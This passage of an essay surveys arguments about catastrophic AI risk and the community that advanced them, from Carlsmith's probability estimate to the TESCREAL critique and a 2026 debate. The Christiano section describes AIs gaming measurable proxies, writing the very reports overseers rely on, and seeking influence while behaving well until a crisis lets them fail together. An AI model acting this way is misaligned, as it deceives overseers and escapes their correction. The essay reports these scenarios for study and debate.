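They are, in order, the chances that (1) people can build powerful agents that plan, (2) people have strong incentives to build them, (3) safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, (4) some unsafe ones seek power and do great damage, (5) this problem grows until people lose power permanently, and (6) the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. Soares objected in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that one could equally well list the many things that have to go right for people to survive. Multiplying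 the probabilities is sound if each conditional probability is, so the dispute is about the individual figures. If the third and fifth were each 0.9, for example, the product would be about 26%.

### Failure without a rogue AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a catastrophe that doesn't require any single AI to break away from human control. Companies and governments put many AIs in charge of important work and train them on what they can measure. In Burden and colleagues' account, AIs meant to prevent crime learn to reduce the number of reported crimes, and AIs meant to improve lives learn to raise reported satisfaction. The figures keep improving while people lose the ability to tell what is happening or change it.

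Christiano's story extends Wiener's bottle factory example to a whole society. The owner of a real factory would eventually notice the unsold bottles, but in the story, AIs also produce the reports that people would use to notice such a problem.

In the second half of Christiano's essay, training accidentally produces AIs that seek influence, because influence helps them score well. They behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, weakens the people in charge, and then many of them fail at once. Christiano kept Omohundro's drives but dropped the assumptions that AI would suddenly become much more capable and that a single machine would cause the catastrophe.

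Christiano called the two halves of "What Failure Looks Like" a whimper and a bang, terms Bostrom had also used in 2002. In an appendix, Bostrom had described an "evolutionary whimper" in which machine minds multiply and compete. Those that spend some of their resources on things people value, which he called hobbies, are outcompeted by those that spend everything on growth. He distinguished falling behind others from losing what one already owns. Suppose people and AIs begin with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows by 2% a year while the AIs' grows by 10%. After 50 years, people are about 2.7 times as rich as before but own only 2.2% of the total. They might live comfortably on that if their property is well protected, as Hanson hoped, but otherwise they could lose everything.

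Six researchers led by Jan Kulveit developed a similar idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. If AIs fill these roles more cheaply, that need disappears. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, like some governments that live on oil money, has less reason to listen to voters, and it can change the laws in favour of those companies. This can happen without anyone losing control of a particular AI.

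People who saw the danger could tell their obedient AIs to prevent it, but they would have to act together, because any country or company that did so alone might fall behind its rivals. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2002, suggesting that only a single agent at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, might be able to stop the process. Gradual disempowerment need not end in extinction, and losing power is less certain to lead to death than it is in the paperclip example.

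### The community behind the arguments

A few hundred people on mailing lists could influence a field because several of them later found money and institutions. According to *the misfit prodigy*, a biographical chapter about Bostrom, he came across the IT entrepreneur James Martin, whose fortune later helped establish the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky's blog posts led to LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Yudkowsky wants to stop the AI industry, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anybody else to speed up general AI, by getting so many people interested in it.

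Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. (Effective altruism tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.) This explains how arguments can spread without much outside criticism, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

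Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts knew the fewest such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who hear them, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

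The most hostile criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and argued that these movements share roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that the movements' promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse both drive the race to build general AI, to the detriment of people whom AI already harms.

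Some of the early record supports them. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, a supposed decline in intelligence because less gifted people have more children, among the possible causes of a crunch. But he added that IQ scores were rising and that human evolution was probably too slow to matter. In 2023 he apologised for a racist e-mail he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh (2023) had already answered an earlier version of the criticism, comparing it to a conspiracy theory that lumps together people with opposed politics. Ozy Brennan (2024) also objected in *Asterisk* that the groups disagree about a lot. Even the Extropians disagreed among themselves about whether to delay the Singularity. More importantly, where an argument came from doesn't determine whether its premises are true.

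Gebru and Torres also made an engineering objection that doesn't depend on the history of anyone's ideas. They argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined range of uses, and that developers should build systems for specific tasks instead. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop much the same projects, but for a different reason.

### The Extropians meet again

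In January 2026 four former members of the Extropians list debated AI online: Yudkowsky, the philosopher Max More, the designer Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, who had worked with Bostrom at Oxford. The writer who reported the debate in Mindplex describes himself as firmly in favour of AI, so his report may not give Yudkowsky's side at its best.

Because ageing will kill everyone now alive unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, More emphasised the danger of not building advanced AI. Bostrom had written in 2002 that a delay long enough for almost everyone to die might itself count as a disaster, depending on how much weight one gives to the people living now. In 1998, Yudkowsky resisted when Bostrom wanted to wait a year for safety, but he now proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. He would count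 that as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

The others preferred several imperfect safeguards to the single foolproof one he demanded. As with Drexler's critics, extra safeguards help most if they fail independently, which is unlikely against an AI clever enough to look for a way past all of them.

Some of them also expected language models to help build a more transparent successor that would reason like a scientist. Such a successor would be designed, like the machine described in 2001. If they are right, Yudkowsky's objection to black boxes will be much weaker, but his older argument about programmers who choose the wrong goal will apply again.

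Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought they might have invented the paperclip maximiser, so its origin is no clearer than that of the Riemann example. Vita-More said they were all good people who had known one another for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this as a sign that some misalignment is normal and even useful, which is true among people who have roughly equal power and can walk away from an argument.
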